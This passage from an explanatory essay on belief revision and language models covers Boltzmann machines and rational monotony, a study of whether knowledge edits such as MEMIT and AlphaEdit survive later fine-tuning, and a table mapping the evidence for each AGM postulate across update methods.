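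Another option is to build the learner out of belief change from the start. Schwind, Inoue and colleagues do this for binary classifiers in *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, and Aravanis describes their results as competitive with standard machine learning. The choice of revision method affects what such a learner can discover. Aravanis cites a result by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets that lexicographic revision can, under suitable assumptions, lead a learner to the truth in any problem where some method would. Natural revision, which disturbs an agent's other beliefs as little as possible, can't always do so. Minimizing disturbance may therefore stop an agent from learning.

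### A network that ranks worlds

Some networks satisfy rational monotony automatically because they rank worlds directly. In a Boltzmann machine, an older type of network, every complete state x of the units has an energy E(x). Its probability is

*p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T)*,

where T is called the temperature. As T approaches zero, the probability of B given A approaches 1 exactly when B is true in all the lowest-energy states where A is true. The energies are then a plausibility ordering, with low energy for high plausibility, and by Lehmann and Magidor's result the defaults satisfy rational monotony. At higher temperatures, if "normally" means "at least 90% of the time", rational monotony can fail just as it did for the antihistamine tablets.

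Training a Boltzmann machine changes its energies and therefore its ordering, but the new ordering still satisfies rational monotony, whichever defaults have changed. A language model lacks even this limited guarantee. It computes a separate next-token distribution for each prompt, and nothing in its design ensures that its answers about antihistamines and antihistamine tablets reflect a single ordering.

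### Do edits survive later training?

Developers often fine-tune a model after correcting it, for reasons unrelated to the correction. The correction should survive this, according to Parikh's relevance axiom. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits survive in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used either common-sense questions or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 ZsRE edits that worked before and after fine-tuning on the common-sense questions.

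| Model and editing method | After editing | After LoRA fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 84.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |

Most combinations lost many edits, and no type of fine-tuning was consistently the safest. Full fine-tuning did less damage than LoRA to the edits in GPT-J but far more to those in Llama 2. In a smaller comparison, training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer.

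AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its null-space projection is responsible, because it confines edits to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, and later training can freely overwrite those. But Yang and colleagues found that the projection removes almost nothing at its default setting, which counts against this explanation. Edits that had caused a larger change in the model's internal activity were more likely to survive.

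When fine-tuning erased an edit, the old belief did not always return. One edit changed the origin of the television series *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again. Another changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A few edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning. Developers should test an edited model again after any further training, because losing a correction may not return the model to its earlier state.

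These losses are worse than the fragility of natural revision, because Vacuity requires every AGM method to keep a newly acquired belief when later information contradicts nothing the agent believes. The common-sense questions may have contradicted some of the models' beliefs, but hardly any of their beliefs about where Laurent Cars worked. The *Savdhaan India* answer also changed twice, so the edit followed by fine-tuning breaks the condition in Aravanis's second theorem.

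Many of the edits in these tests inserted false claims, and a true correction that fits the model's other knowledge might last longer. Beliefs from synthetic documents might also last longer, since they withstood challenges in conversation much better than AlphaEdit's edits did. Cheng and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

### The evidence for each postulate

In the table below, "satisfied" means a postulate held in most tested cases, and "violated" means failures were common. Inclusion and Vacuity apply only when new information is compatible with what the agent believes. Tests of targeted edits almost always replace a belief with one that contradicts it, so they leave these two postulates untested. Training a model on documents about invented organisations is a better test, because the model has no earlier beliefs about those organisations. The reality drift that Nutter and colleagues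 found after such training is therefore evidence that models violate both postulates. AGM-Bench also covers Extensionality, but its main findings don't include a result for it, so the table lists Extensionality as untested.

| Condition | Information in the prompt | Targeted edit to the weights | Synthetic documents | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Violated: Powell and colleagues | Violated: Hase and colleagues, against a Bayesian ideal | Satisfied for most claims: Slocum and colleagues | Violated: Zhou and colleagues, for GRACE |
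| Success | Satisfied: *AGM-Bench* | Satisfied at first: Huang and colleagues | Satisfied for most claims: Slocum and colleagues | Satisfied: Jung and colleagues, for LightEdit |
| Inclusion | Violated: *AGM-Bench* | Untested | Violated: Nutter and colleagues | Untested |
| Vacuity | Satisfied by GPT-5.1: Sadhu and colleagues | Untested | Violated: Nutter and colleagues | Untested |
| Consistency | Satisfied: *AGM-Bench* | Violated: Hase and colleagues, in a model already inconsistent | Violated for claims against basic knowledge: Slocum and colleagues | Untested |
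| Extensionality | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Superexpansion | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Subexpansion (rational monotony) | Satisfied by the best models in a partial test: Kirkpatrick and Sterken | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Darwiche–Pearl postulates | Violated: *AGM-Bench* | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Relevance axiom, after one change | Violated: *AGM-Bench* | Violated: Hakimi and colleagues | Violated: Nutter and colleagues | Satisfied: Jung and colleagues, for LightEdit |
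| Relevance axiom, after later changes | Violated: *AGM-Bench* | Violated: Cheng and colleagues | Untested | Untested |
| Conditional preservation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
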